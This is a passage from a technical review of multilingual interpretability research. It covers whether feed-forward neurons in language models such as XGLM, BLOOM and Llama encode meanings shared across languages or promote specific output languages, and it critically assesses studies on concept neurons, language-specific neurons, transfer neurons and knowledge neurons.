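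An experiment that asked for the opposite of "men" is more informative about outputs. The model trained on 90% English failed to answer "women" when the prompt was in Arabic, and it lacked a group of active features about men and women that appeared in most other languages. When the researchers added this group's output vectors to the residual stream and weakened another group that copied "men" from the prompt, the model gave the correct Arabic answer. This indicates that output vectors the model uses in other languages can lead to the right word in Arabic. It doesn't show that the features normally have this effect, because the researchers had to search for a suitable strength, with multipliers of up to 30. The vectors may promote the Arabic word directly, or later layers may translate the meaning they add. A list of the vectors' promoted tokens would help to distinguish these explanations.

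## Whether the same neurons serve the same meaning in different languages

Several languages share some transcoder features, but this doesn't establish whether any single neuron has the same role in English and in Chinese. Most researchers studying that question have used the input test, which records when neurons are active, and fewer have used the causal test, which changes the activations to see what happens.

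### Comparing activity on translated sentences

An early study by Bhattacharya and Bojar in 2023 used the 1.7-billion-parameter version of XGLM. They fed it Czech and English versions of the same sentences, one word piece at a time, and recorded the activation of every feed-forward neuron. They call the input side of a feed-forward layer its "detectors" and the output side its "combinators", which roughly correspond to keys and values. This first study measured only the detectors.

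For each layer, they listed the ten most active detectors for every partial sentence. The English lists contained considerably more distinct detectors than the Czech ones, probably because XGLM was trained on much more English. The number of detectors that appeared only for Czech dropped in the middle layers (about 8 to 15 of 24), but the number that appeared only for English did not. They also trained classifiers to tell from the detectors' activations whether a text was Czech or English, and these worked best near the input and the output. The middle layers therefore seemed the least language-specific.

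A detector that is active in both languages does not necessarily respond to meaning. Detector 2149 in layer 1 was the most active for both the Czech and English versions of a sentence that begins with "Europol", which is spelled the same in both languages. It was also the most active at the end of the phrase "Europol shall process and transfer", so it may respond strongly to many kinds of text.

Bhattacharya and Bojar (2024), in *Understanding the role of FFNs in driving multilingual behavior in LLMs*, extended the work to four sizes of XGLM and to English paired with Czech, French, German and Hindi, and found a less consistent pattern. They first measured the distance between the activations for matching partial sentences in two languages. By this measure, detectors in three of the models became more alike across languages in deeper layers, while those in the largest model were most alike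 in the middle layers. These distances reach about 20,000 and do not seem to be adjusted for the size of the activations, so they could shrink just because the neurons are less active. Bhattacharya and Bojar then compared which neurons were most active overall, and found that the early and middle detectors were the most alike. This second result is hard to reconcile with the 2023 finding that layers near the input are language-specific.

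Bhattacharya and Bojar also compared English sentences from different test sets. The detectors in the early and middle layers again had similar rankings, even though the sentences did not match in meaning. Similar rankings across languages in these layers are therefore weak evidence of shared meanings, and Bhattacharya and Bojar attribute them to "shallow" processing.

The 2024 study also measured combinators, but these measurements don't supply the evidence about individual neurons' outputs that the first study lacked. A combinator's activation is one coordinate of the layer's summed output, to which every active neuron contributes. Two languages could therefore produce similar sums from different value vectors, or different sums from largely the same ones. In the largest model, the combinator rankings for translated sentences were almost uncorrelated across languages, except between English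 and German and between English and French.

In *From Neurons to Semantics*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested newer models and linked neuron activity more closely to meaning. They recorded which feed-forward neurons were on or off for each sentence, then checked whether this record was closer to that of the sentence's translation than to that of any other sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, matching between English and widely used languages succeeded in both directions for 57.8% of sentences from the Tatoeba collection, compared with 16.9% using ordinary sentence vectors. On another collection, FLORES-200, the neuron records succeeded for 87.1% and the sentence vectors for 83.8%.

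The on-off pattern of the neurons evidently carries much of a sentence's meaning in a form that different languages share. Matching worked best in the middle layers and depended heavily on the languages, with a score of 0.84 for Italian and French but only 0.18 for Italian and Uighur. These scores are for thousands of neurons together, so they do not show whether any single neuron responds to, for example, dogs in both Italian and French.

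### Scoring each neuron for a concept

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank looked for neurons that serve the same meaning in different languages. They worked mainly with BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model whose developers released copies saved at several points in training. They chose 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy". For each one, they gathered between 100 and 1,000 English sentences containing the word in that sense, plus 1,000 sentences without it, and used a translation model to translate them into the other languages.

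They then scored every feed-forward neuron by how well its activation separated the two groups. A sentence's score is the neuron's highest activation on any of its tokens. If the sentences are sorted by this score, and the $k$-th sentence that contains the concept is in place $r_k$, the neuron's average precision is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

where $P$ is the number of sentences with the concept. Suppose there are two such sentences, and a neuron puts them in first and third place. Its average precision is $(1/1 + 2/3)/2$, or about 0.83. A perfect neuron would score 1. A neuron that ignores the concept would score roughly the share of sentences that contain it, which here is between 0.09 and 0.5, depending on the concept.

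Each concept therefore has a list of scores in each language, one per neuron. If the same neurons specialise in earthquakes in Spanish and in Hindi, the two lists should be correlated. The correlations were weak after 1,000 training steps and much stronger by step 100,000, then changed little up to step 400,000. Scores tended to be more similar between languages that share a script, but script was only part of the explanation. Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related but use different scripts, had highly similar scores. In a model the researchers trained themselves, the scores for Germanic and Romance languages were more similar to each other than to those for African languages such as Swahili and Zulu, although all of these languages use the Latin alphabet.

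Late in BLOOM-560M's training, any two languages shared on average about one sixth of their 500 highest-scoring neurons, or roughly 83. The model has around 100,000 feed-forward neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share only two or three. The actual overlap is strong evidence that many neurons pass something close to the input test. But about five sixths of the top Spanish neurons for a concept were not among the top 500 in a given other language. Some of these may have ranked just below the cut-off, and others may be specific to Spanish.

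The location of the shared neurons helps to show whether they respond to meanings or to word forms. The first few layers contained many high-scoring neurons, but languages shared few of them, as expected if these neurons recognise particular strings of letters. The overlap was concentrated in layers 10 to 17 of 24. In roughly the same part of the model, a classifier had more difficulty identifying the text's language from the residual stream. The larger BLOOM-7B1 showed the same trends.

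A high score does not prove that a neuron represents the concept itself. Sentences about earthquakes often mention places, dates and damage, and names and numbers usually stay the same in translation. A neuron that responds to reports of disasters could score well for "earthquake" in every language.

### Why shared activity leaves the output open

Average precision has a more basic limitation. It is calculated from a neuron's activation $m_i$, not its value vector $v_i$, so it doesn't measure what the value vector encodes. The on-off records that Huang and colleagues compared have the same limitation. A neuron could respond to mentions of earthquakes in every language and still promote only the English word "earthquake".

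Training may not eliminate such neurons, even though they push Spanish text towards English words, because later layers can compensate. They can do this by raising the scores of all Spanish words or by responding to the "earthquake" direction and adding the Spanish word, "terremoto". In a model trained mostly on English, this could take fewer neurons than building a value vector for every language.

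### Activating Spanish neurons and getting English text

For each of 200 concepts, Riemenschneider and Frank took the 500 neurons that scored highest for the concept on Spanish text and held each one at its median activation on Spanish sentences containing the concept. With those neurons held fixed, they generated 100 short texts per concept. The prompt was only a marker with no words, so it specified neither the topic nor the language. They used a program to identify the language of each text.

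The result depended on how long the model had been trained. At step 10,000, the neurons for "earthquake" produced mostly Spanish text about tremors and volcanoes, along with substantial amounts of English, Portuguese and Chinese. By step 400,000, most of the texts were in English, including one that began with strong earthquakes in Japan. Neurons selected from Chinese text also produced English at the later stage, and neurons selected from Swahili text never produced a notable amount of Swahili.

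The meaning transferred, but the fully trained model did not write in Spanish, the language in which the researchers had found the neurons. It should have done so if the neurons had simply promoted Spanish words associated with earthquakes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the neurons, as a group, influence meaning in a way that isn't tied to Spanish.

It is less clear what the neurons contribute instead. They may supply a language-independent meaning, with the model defaulting to the language it saw most in training because it has no other cue. Or their value vectors may directly promote English words such as "earthquake". Either would produce English text from an empty prompt. The published language counts cover only texts generated under the intervention, so there is no baseline for how often BLOOM writes English without it.

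A Spanish prompt would separate the two explanations better. If the same neurons made a Spanish sentence more likely to continue with "terremoto", and the model kept writing in Spanish, that would meet an important part of the causal test. If the model switched to English, the value vectors would look much more like English ones. Riemenschneider and Frank leave open whether a model can reliably use shared neurons when it writes in a particular language, especially one with little training data.

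The evidence about meaning is weaker than the evidence about language. The researchers counted languages in thousands of texts but did not report how many were about the right concept. One of the four printed examples from step 400,000, the text for "earthquake" with neurons from Chinese, mentions a risk to "the city and infrastructure" but no earthquake. Holding 500 neurons at once also cannot show what any one of them does. If the overlap with English is typical, about 83 of the Spanish neurons are also among the best for English, and these alone might account for the English text.

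### Neurons that matter in every language

Other research starts from whole languages rather than single concepts. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. A neuron counts as "language-related" for Thai, for example, if removing it changes the model's internal output by at least a set amount on every Thai test sentence. A neuron that is language-related for all six languages is "shared", and one that is language-related for Thai but not shared is "exclusive" to Thai.

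The label "exclusive" is misleading, because by this formula a neuron that matters in French and German but not in Swahili counts as exclusive to both French and German. "Neuron" also has a broader meaning here than elsewhere, as it includes rows and columns of the attention matrices. The shared and exclusive groups each made up around 0.3% of a model's neurons.

Because removing neurons one at a time would take too long, Chen and colleagues calculated how much each one changes the output of its own layer. For a feed-forward neuron, this works out as

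$$\text{impact}_i = \|v_i\|\sqrt{\sum_t m_{i,t}^2}$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is its activation at token $t$ and $\|v_i\|$ is the length of its value vector. This brings in the output side, but only through its length. A neuron that promotes "dog" in ten languages has the same impact as one that promotes commas, provided that their activations and the lengths of their value vectors are the same.

The researchers then measured how much the model's perplexity in each language $\ell$ rose when they deactivated the shared neurons, compared with the exclusive ones:

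$$\text{Imp}^{\ell} = \frac{\Delta\text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{shared}}\,/\,|N_{\text{shared}}|}{\Delta\text{PPL}^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}}\,/\,|N^{\ell}_{\text{exclusive}}|}$$

Here $|N|$ is the number of neurons in a group, so a value of 1 means that shared and exclusive neurons are equally important on average. Chen and colleagues call shared neurons "language-agnostic" when they are far more important than exclusive ones, and suggest that these neurons support abstract thought.

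In older models such as LLaMA 1 and the Qwen1.5 series, shared and exclusive neurons were about equally important. In the Qwen2.5 series, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones. Removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. Newer models also had a higher ratio of shared to exclusive neurons. Within a model series, this ratio had an average correlation of 0.92 with scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and mathematics.

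These are clear trends, but the size of the difference partly reflects the choice of measure. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction error. If perplexity starts at 10, increasing the error by 1 raises it to 27, and increasing the error by 5 raises it to 1,484. The second increase is 5 times the first in error but about 86 times the first in perplexity.

A neuron can be indispensable in every language without representing any concept. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from their analysis because these were active on every task and at many token positions. Such neurons might, for example, keep the residual stream at a suitable scale, and removing them could damage performance in all six languages at once. The deactivation results show that newer models depend heavily on neurons shared across languages, but Chen and colleagues used general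 web text and did not test whether a particular neuron affects a particular word.

Chen and colleagues also trained selected neurons on additional multilingual text. In Llama 3.2 3B, training the shared neurons raised scores on translated school mathematics problems by an average of 5.7 points, compared with 3.6 for exclusive neurons and 0.7 for random ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose shared neurons they consider already well developed, training the exclusive neurons added 4.0 points. These results suggest that the categories are useful for training, but a neuron may help with mathematics in Thai for reasons other than having the same meaning across languages.

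Other studies use similar labels for different things. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) uses average precision to measure how well a neuron's activation identifies a text's language, rather than a concept, in a set of Finnish–English models. It calls a neuron language-agnostic if it scores 0.55 or less for both languages. This definition also includes neurons that respond to nothing in particular. Language-specific neurons were rare in the middle layers, and adding translated sentence pairs to the training data did not notably change the number of language-agnostic neurons.

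*Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) instead calls neurons "all-shared" if they are active for every language tested. In the Llama and Qwen models, both all-shared neurons and neurons that were never active became more common in the middle layers. A neuron for a rare meaning could fall into several of these categories, depending on whether the test sentences mentioned that meaning.

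### Single neurons in nine languages

Arora and colleagues provide the best evidence about individual neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Hindi and Arabic, using 54 prompts in all. For each prompt, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. This estimate depends on the direction of the neuron's value vector, including its effects through later layers, whereas a measure of the neuron's activity does not.

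To find neurons tied to one word, they calculated each neuron's AUROC. For "hot", this is the probability that the neuron contributes more on a random "hot" prompt than on a random prompt about another word. There are nine "hot" prompts, one per language, and 45 others. A score of 1 means the neuron contributed more on every "hot" prompt than on any of the others. That is very unlikely by luck, since there are about 5.3 billion ways to pick nine prompts out of 54. Shared spelling can't explain it either, because the languages use five scripts.

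The table shows a selection of the neurons. The sign after each number indicates whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative.

| Neuron | Word in the prompt | Automatic description | AUROC | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, 7012− | hot | Words such as "calent" and "calore" | 1.000 | 1.38% |
| Layer 14, 13885− | hot or cold | The temperature unit °C | 1.000 | 1.04% |
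| Layer 16, 1694+ | hot | "Hot" and its variants | 1.000 | 1.66% |
| Layer 19, 5652− | hot or cold | Heat, temperature and warming | 0.000 | −1.09% |
| Layer 26, 878+ | fast | Short Cyrillic strings | 1.000 | 15.65% |
| Layer 26, 5654+ | cold | High temperature | 0.988 | 3.82% |
| Layer 27, 3345− | big | Phrases for small or medium | 1.000 | 5.00% |

The neuron in layer 16 comes close to the ideal for the input test, at least for these prompts. The neuron in layer 19 was involved in every prompt about temperature, whatever the language, but it lowered the scores of the likely answers, which shows why the sign of the output matters.

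The last three neurons may be more relevant to outputs. The description of the neuron in layer 27 fits "small", the answer when the prompt asks for the opposite of "big". The description of neuron 5654 in layer 26 concerns high temperatures, which fits "hot", the opposite of "cold". These two neurons appear to help produce the answer rather than recognise the question. The other neuron in layer 26 made by far the largest contribution to answers meaning "slow" in all nine languages, but its description mentions only Cyrillic text, so someone who relied on the description would have classified it as a neuron for Russian.

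Arora and colleagues place the concept neurons in the early and middle layers, but their list includes several with near-perfect scores in layers 22 to 27 of a 32-layer model. Vocabulary projection is fairly informative at that depth, so an obvious next step would be to multiply these neurons' value vectors by the unembedding matrix. The paper does not report which tokens they promote, or any steering of the antonym neurons. A positive contribution in nine languages could come from a value vector that promotes the word for "small" in each language, or from one that promotes only the English word and relies on later layers to translate it.

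Some concept neurons do not cover all nine languages. A neuron for "slow" in layer 14 made no measurable contribution to prompts about other words and has an AUROC of 0.944, the score expected if it contributed in eight of the nine languages. By the same reasoning, a neuron for smallness in the same layer, with an AUROC of 0.889, probably covers seven. The researchers found only tens of neurons that strongly encode a concept or a scale such as temperature, compared with hundreds that encode the language of the prompt. However, they tested only six common adjectives and used a fairly strict threshold for counting a neuron.

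Some neurons seem to respond to the same grammatical features across languages rather than to the same word meanings. In tests of subject–verb agreement, one neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages, including English "EVs" and the Russian plural form "sinimi" (deep blue). Another, in layer 30, activated positively on English "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Counting it as active in both languages would be correct but misleading, because its value vector has opposite effects in the two cases.

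In the same paper, Arora and colleagues asked a model 50 questions in English about the capital of the state that contains a given city, and varied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal value. In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Varying the same neuron while asking these questions in Hindi or Arabic would directly test whether it has the same effect in those languages.

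### Facts that several languages share

Research on "knowledge neurons" comes closer to combining a specific meaning with a test of the output. A knowledge neuron is one that strongly affects whether a model completes a fact correctly, for example by naming the capital of a country. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) and *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) both locate such neurons with versions of a method called integrated gradients. In its basic form, the method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value $m_i$ and adds up the effect on the probability $p$ of the correct answer:

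$$A_i = m_i\int_0^1 p'(\alpha m_i)\,d\alpha = p(m_i) - p(0)$$

For one neuron on its own, the score equals the amount by which the answer's probability would fall if the neuron were silent. A neuron with a high score in both English and Chinese therefore helps the model produce the English answer in one case and the Chinese answer in the other, rather than merely being active in both. The main exception is a fact whose answer is spelled the same in both languages, such as "Berlin" in English and German.

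*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* reports neurons that store facts independently of language, and supports this with experiments in which edits to these neurons carried over between languages. It also finds that separate neurons can store the same fact, so two languages might use different neurons for a fact the model can recall in both. *One Mind, Many Tongues* built a multilingual set of fill-in-the-blank facts to find language-independent neurons, and changed the neurons' activations to check that it had located the right ones.

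*Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) finds the feed-forward neurons associated with a fact in each language separately, then keeps only those that appear in every language's set. This is a demanding criterion, and it becomes stricter with each added language. In the two models examined, the shared neurons were most common in the middle layers and the last layer. Those in the last layer are notable because no later layer can translate what they add.

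To change a fact, the method optimises new values for these neurons and applies them when the relevant subject comes up. A successful edit is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence of what the neurons encoded beforehand. If a neuron responds to questions about France in both English and Chinese, an optimised update can make it promote the new answer in both languages, even if its old value vector promoted only an English word. The edit confirms that the model can be changed in the same place for both languages. *One Mind, Many Tongues* checks its selection of neurons by changing their activations while leaving their value vectors alone. This is a better test of the original outputs, provided that the answers are written differently in each language.

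## Value vectors that promote a language rather than a meaning

A neuron that promotes one meaning in many languages cannot determine whether the model outputs "perro" or "dog". Some other part of the model has to determine the language, possibly other feed-forward neurons whose value vectors are language directions. A value vector that promotes "perro", "gato", "caballo" and "vaca" (dog, cat, horse and cow) could be a language direction or a vector for animals in Spanish. Only a language direction would also raise the scores of unrelated Spanish words, such as "ventana" (window) and "aunque" (although).

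Most of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers look for neurons that are active mainly on text in one language, change their activations and observe which language the model writes. These studies do not examine the tokens that value vectors promote.

### Neurons that are active mainly in one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the most widely used measure, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran models on Wikipedia text in seven languages, with 100 million tokens for each, and recorded the share of tokens $p_k$ on which a neuron was active in language $k$. LAPE is the entropy of these shares after dividing them by their total:

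$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k, \qquad p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

A low value means that a few languages account for most of the neuron's activity. The researchers kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest values and required each to be active often enough in at least one language. In the largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, a neuron had to be active on more than 51.5% of that language's tokens.

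A neuron can have low entropy and still respond to more than one language. Suppose one neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of the other six languages, and another is active on 60% of French and Spanish tokens but on none in the other five. The French neuron has an entropy of 1.23 and the French–Spanish neuron only 0.69, so by this measure the shared neuron is more specific. Andrylie and colleagues point out that the method counts a shared neuron like this as specific to both languages.

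Tang and colleagues also count a neuron as active whenever its gate is positive, regardless of the linear input, so LAPE cannot show whether the neuron adds or subtracts its value vector.

Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 70B. They set the activations of one language's neurons to zero, asked the model questions on a wide range of subjects, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the average rating for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, whereas zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The effect sometimes extended to other languages. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the rating for French from 4.19 to 2.50 and the rating for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29.

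One printed answer suggests that losing the Simplified Chinese neurons disrupted the language of the model's output more than its meaning. The question, in Simplified Chinese, asked how a climber feels at the top of Mount Everest. Without those neurons, the model still described an excited climber at the summit, but it mixed Traditional Chinese characters with English sentences and inserted Latin letters into the Chinese name of the mountain.

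The researchers also ran the opposite test, raising the neurons' activations to their average for the language of the question. The share of Indonesian questions that LLaMA-2 answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, while the average rating of the content rose only from 4.16 to 4.28. Vectors for a few Indonesian topics could hardly have this effect on such varied questions, so the result suggests that the vectors promote the language itself.

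It is less clear that the value vectors of these neurons promote the language directly. About 7,000 of the neurons are in the model's second layer, while layers 5 to 47 have around 100 each and the last four layers have more than 1,000 each. Neurons in the second layer probably help the model process its input. Removing them could spoil a Chinese answer because the model can no longer interpret the Chinese question, and activating them could make later layers respond as if the input were Chinese. Since the researchers changed early and late neurons together, their results do not separate these effects from a direct effect on the next word.

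### Changing the language of the text

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, selected neurons by average precision, the measure Riemenschneider and Frank later used for concepts. A neuron scores high if its average activation separates texts in one language from texts in five others. For each language, the researchers took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones, which tend to have lower activations in that language than in the others. They then fixed all 2,000 at their median values for that language and had the model generate 100 texts from an empty prompt.

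The table gives the percentage of texts in the target language before and after this intervention.

| Target language | XGLM 564M | BLOOM 1.7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 → 89 | 37 → 88 | 83 → 89 |
| German | 0 → 95 | 0 → 86 | 0 → 23 |
| French | 0 → 90 | 13 → 98 | 2 → 7 |
| Spanish | 2 → 78 | 18 → 97 | 1 → 35 |
| Chinese | 7 → 79 | 6 → 90 | 0 → 50 |
| Japanese | 7 → 99 | 0 → 97 | 1 → 10 |

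The low-scoring neurons were sometimes essential. In BLOOM, setting only the high-scoring Chinese neurons to fixed values produced Chinese text 1% of the time, while setting only the low-scoring ones did so 89% of the time. A search for neurons with high activations in Chinese would have missed most of the effect.

Neurons selected for Spanish itself produce Spanish, whereas the concept neurons that Riemenschneider and Frank selected from Spanish text produced mostly English. The two selection methods evidently find neurons with different functions, although the experiments used BLOOM models of different sizes.

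Some of the generated texts seem to reflect a topic associated with a language more than the language itself. XGLM wrote a list of Latin American countries when its Spanish neurons were held fixed, and in a translation task its German neurons tended to make it produce the word "Deutsch". Value vectors that promote words associated with a language could have caused both.

Translation by Llama 2 7B provides better evidence for a language direction. Kojima and colleagues asked the model to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming one. Fixing the Spanish neurons raised the share of Spanish outputs from 4% to 77%. It also raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, from 3.3 to 16.6. A push towards a few Spanish topics would not make the model translate sentences on many subjects. However, fixing the neurons rarely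 overrode an explicit instruction. When the prompt asked for German, the model produced Spanish only 1% of the time.

Kojima and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than Tang and colleagues. They count 1.36 million neurons in Llama 2 7B, while Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 feed-forward neurons. Most of the candidates in Kojima and colleagues' experiment must therefore be units other than feed-forward neurons, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from feed-forward value vectors.

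### Newer models and more languages

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B and three other recent models in 21 languages. They again found neurons that influence the output language, but in Llama 3.1 these were mostly in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with few in the early layers. Fewer layers follow these neurons to transform what they add, so a direct effect on the next word is more plausible than in LLaMA-2.

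The researchers asked six simple questions in every language and tried to make Llama 3.1 answer in a different one. They switched off the neurons for the question's language and added each target-language neuron's average activation to its current value. At best, this worked in 55.4% of cases, compared with about 43% when they replaced the activations with fixed values, as earlier studies had done. It was easier to switch the model into languages that were probably well represented in its training data.

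The answers sometimes changed in content as well as language. When the model was asked in Russian where it came from, with German neurons active, it answered in German that it came from Germany. When it was asked its name in French, it answered in Korean with a Korean name. The value vectors may promote words connected with Germany as well as German words in general, or later layers may select the answer most likely in a German text. Answers to such short personal questions are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

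Related languages share many of these neurons. Swedish and Danish share 290, more than two thirds of each language's set. English has only 61, compared with 681 for Chinese and 1,492 for Tibetan. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found the fewest for English across its models, and very high proportions for Quechua, Swahili and Tamil in some of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that a dominant language needs fewer specialised neurons. If the model defaults to English, it mainly needs neurons that move it away from English.

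With its English neurons switched off, Llama 3.1 answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. With its French neurons switched off as well, it shifted mainly to Russian. Removing vectors that promote a whole language would have this effect, because lowering the scores of all French words makes words in every other language relatively more likely. Some answers stayed in English throughout, so the selected neurons are not the only source of English.

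A neuron may also promote a script rather than a language. Gurgurov and colleagues found that languages with non-Latin scripts had more specialised neurons and shared few of them with Latin-script languages. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) also uses LAPE, but calls the neurons "language-associated" rather than language-specific, and its title favours script as the explanation. In a language with its own script, such as Tibetan, a vector that promotes the script would promote nearly the same tokens as one that promotes the language. Serbian would be a better test, since people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters.

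LAPE can separate any labelled collections of text. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) uses it to find neurons specific to individual programming languages. So if the Japanese texts in a sample discuss Japan more often than the French texts do, a neuron for Japanese geography could appear specific to the Japanese language. Using translations of the same texts would remove most of this bias.

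Researchers disagree about whether these neurons help with tasks other than choosing a language. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports a negative result, while Gurgurov and colleagues found modest gains, mainly in translation and question answering, which they attribute partly to adding to the activations instead of replacing them. The negative result is unsurprising if the neurons mainly select output words, since a model can misunderstand a Hindi question and still answer in fluent Hindi.

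### Transfer neurons

LAPE and average precision both depend on when a neuron is active. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, by Tezuka and Inoue, also considers the neuron's value vector. It proposes that some neurons move the residual stream from a region specific to the input language into a region shared across languages, and that others move it back before the model produces output.

The study covers Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, with Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian as the languages other than English. The researchers ran 1,000 sentences in each language through a model and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The average of these vectors at a given layer is the language's centroid:

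$$C_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} h_{L,k}$$

For the shared region, they first averaged each sentence's vector with that of its English translation, then averaged the results:

$$C_{\text{shared}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{h_{\text{en},k} + h_{L,k}}{2}$$

This definition assumes that the shared region is centred on English. Because that assumption determines which neurons the method selects, the results cannot confirm it.

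Each neuron's score is the average amount by which its scaled value vector moves the state towards a centroid $C$:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\cos(x_k + m_{i,k}v_i,\; C) - \cos(x_k,\; C)\Big]$$

Here $x_k$ is the residual stream entering the feed-forward layer for sentence $k$, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Unlike Tang and colleagues, Tezuka and Inoue use the full activation $m_{i,k}$, including the linear input, so the score reflects whether the neuron adds or subtracts its value vector.

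Suppose the stream had only two coordinates, one for content and one for Japanese, with a state of (4, 1) and a Japanese centroid of (3, 3). Their cosine is 0.857. A neuron that adds (0, 1) raises the cosine to 0.949, so it scores about 0.09. A neuron that adds (−1, 0) only reduces the content coordinate, but it still raises the cosine to 0.894 and scores about 0.04. A positive score therefore does not establish that a value vector is a language direction.

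A related problem is that a real Japanese centroid contains what all texts share at that layer as well as what is particular to Japanese. A neuron that moves any text towards the layer's typical state could therefore score well for every language. Subtracting the average of all the languages' centroids from the Japanese one would reduce this problem.

The researchers looked in layers 1 to 20 for neurons that move the state towards the shared centroid (Type-1), and in layers 21 to 32 for neurons that move it towards a language's own centroid (Type-2). The top 1,000 Type-1 neurons were mainly in the first and middle layers, while most of the top Type-2 neurons were in the last layer. Only the final normalisation comes between that layer and the unembedding matrix, so the value vectors of those neurons are good candidates for vocabulary projection. The researchers measured their distance to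 centroids, but not which tokens they promote.

Tezuka and Inoue then set the top 1,000 Type-1 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, to zero. Translated sentence pairs had been more similar than unrelated pairs, and this change sharply reduced the difference. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. Some of the difference remained for Dutch and Italian, which the researchers attribute to these languages starting out closer to English.

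The same intervention also harmed question answering. On questions the model had originally answered fairly well, the score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian and from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch, but only from 0.66 to 0.51 in Japanese and from 0.64 to 0.58 in Korean. Intervening on random neurons lowered scores by at most 0.04. The targeted neurons clearly matter for question answering, but the pattern does not fit the proposed explanation well. If the damage came from blocking the path to an English-centred region, the Korean score should have fallen more than the Italian one, because Italian is already close to that region.

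Removing the top 1,000 Type-2 neurons delayed the movement towards each language's own region in the last layers, while removing random neurons again had little effect. This is evidence that Type-2 neurons help produce language-specific states. It would be more direct evidence if removing them changed the language of the model's text.

The overlap between languages shows how language-specific the neurons are. The next table gives the approximate number of neurons that two sets of 1,000 share, based on the published overlap for Llama 3 8B.

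| Languages | Shared Type-1 neurons | Shared Type-2 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese and Dutch | 560 | 370 |
| Japanese and Italian | 580 | 410 |
| Japanese and Korean | 680 | 540 |
| Dutch and Italian | 860 | 680 |

It makes sense for languages to share Type-1 neurons, since these move their representations towards much the same region. But Japanese and Dutch, which are unrelated and use different scripts, also share about 370 Type-2 neurons. Two random sets from layers 21 to 32 would share about six. The shared Type-2 neurons cannot be promoting only one of the two languages. They might lower the scores of English words, or move every text towards the typical state for the layer.

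The highest-scoring Type-2 neurons are more specific to the target language. Tezuka and Inoue calculated what fraction of the variation in a neuron's activation depends on whether the text is in that language. For Korean, this averaged 0.17 across the top 1,000 Type-2 neurons, 0.33 across the top 100 and 0.76 across the top 10. The averages for Type-1 neurons never exceeded 0.05. So a small number of late neurons are active mainly on Korean text and move the state strongly towards the Korean centroid. Because that centroid averages over 1,000 sentences with different meanings, these neurons are more likely to promote the Korean language than a Korean topic.

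### Output tokens grouped by language

The most direct evidence about value vectors comes from Ruiz Wilson's master's thesis, *Analysis of Neurons in a Transformer Neural Machine Translation Model* (2024), which studied the 600-million-parameter version of Meta's translation model NLLB-200. He multiplied the value vectors of all 4,096 neurons in the last feed-forward layer by the unembedding matrix, then identified the languages of the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

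He estimated the probability that a token $t$ belongs to language $l$ from its frequency in a collection of 243 million tokens in 108 languages. At first, almost every neuron appeared to be English, because English made up 31% of the collection and Spanish, for example, only 0.7%. A token twice as frequent in Spanish text as in English text would still have counted as English by 22 to 1. Ruiz Wilson corrected this by giving every language equal weight:

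$$\hat{P}(l \mid t) = \frac{P(t \mid l)}{\sum_{l'} P(t \mid l')}$$

Summing these probabilities over a neuron's top tokens gives a language profile, and low entropy means a few languages dominate it. He also used a score, borrowed from search engines, that gives less weight to tokens found in many languages.

The neuron with the lowest entropy promotes Bantu languages. Neuron 2088 promotes two groups: both written forms of Norwegian, and Slovenian, Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian in Latin script. Neuron 2949 lowers the scores of tokens typical of Bosnian and of Serbian in Cyrillic script. At least in these neurons, the model evidently processes Serbian differently depending on its script.

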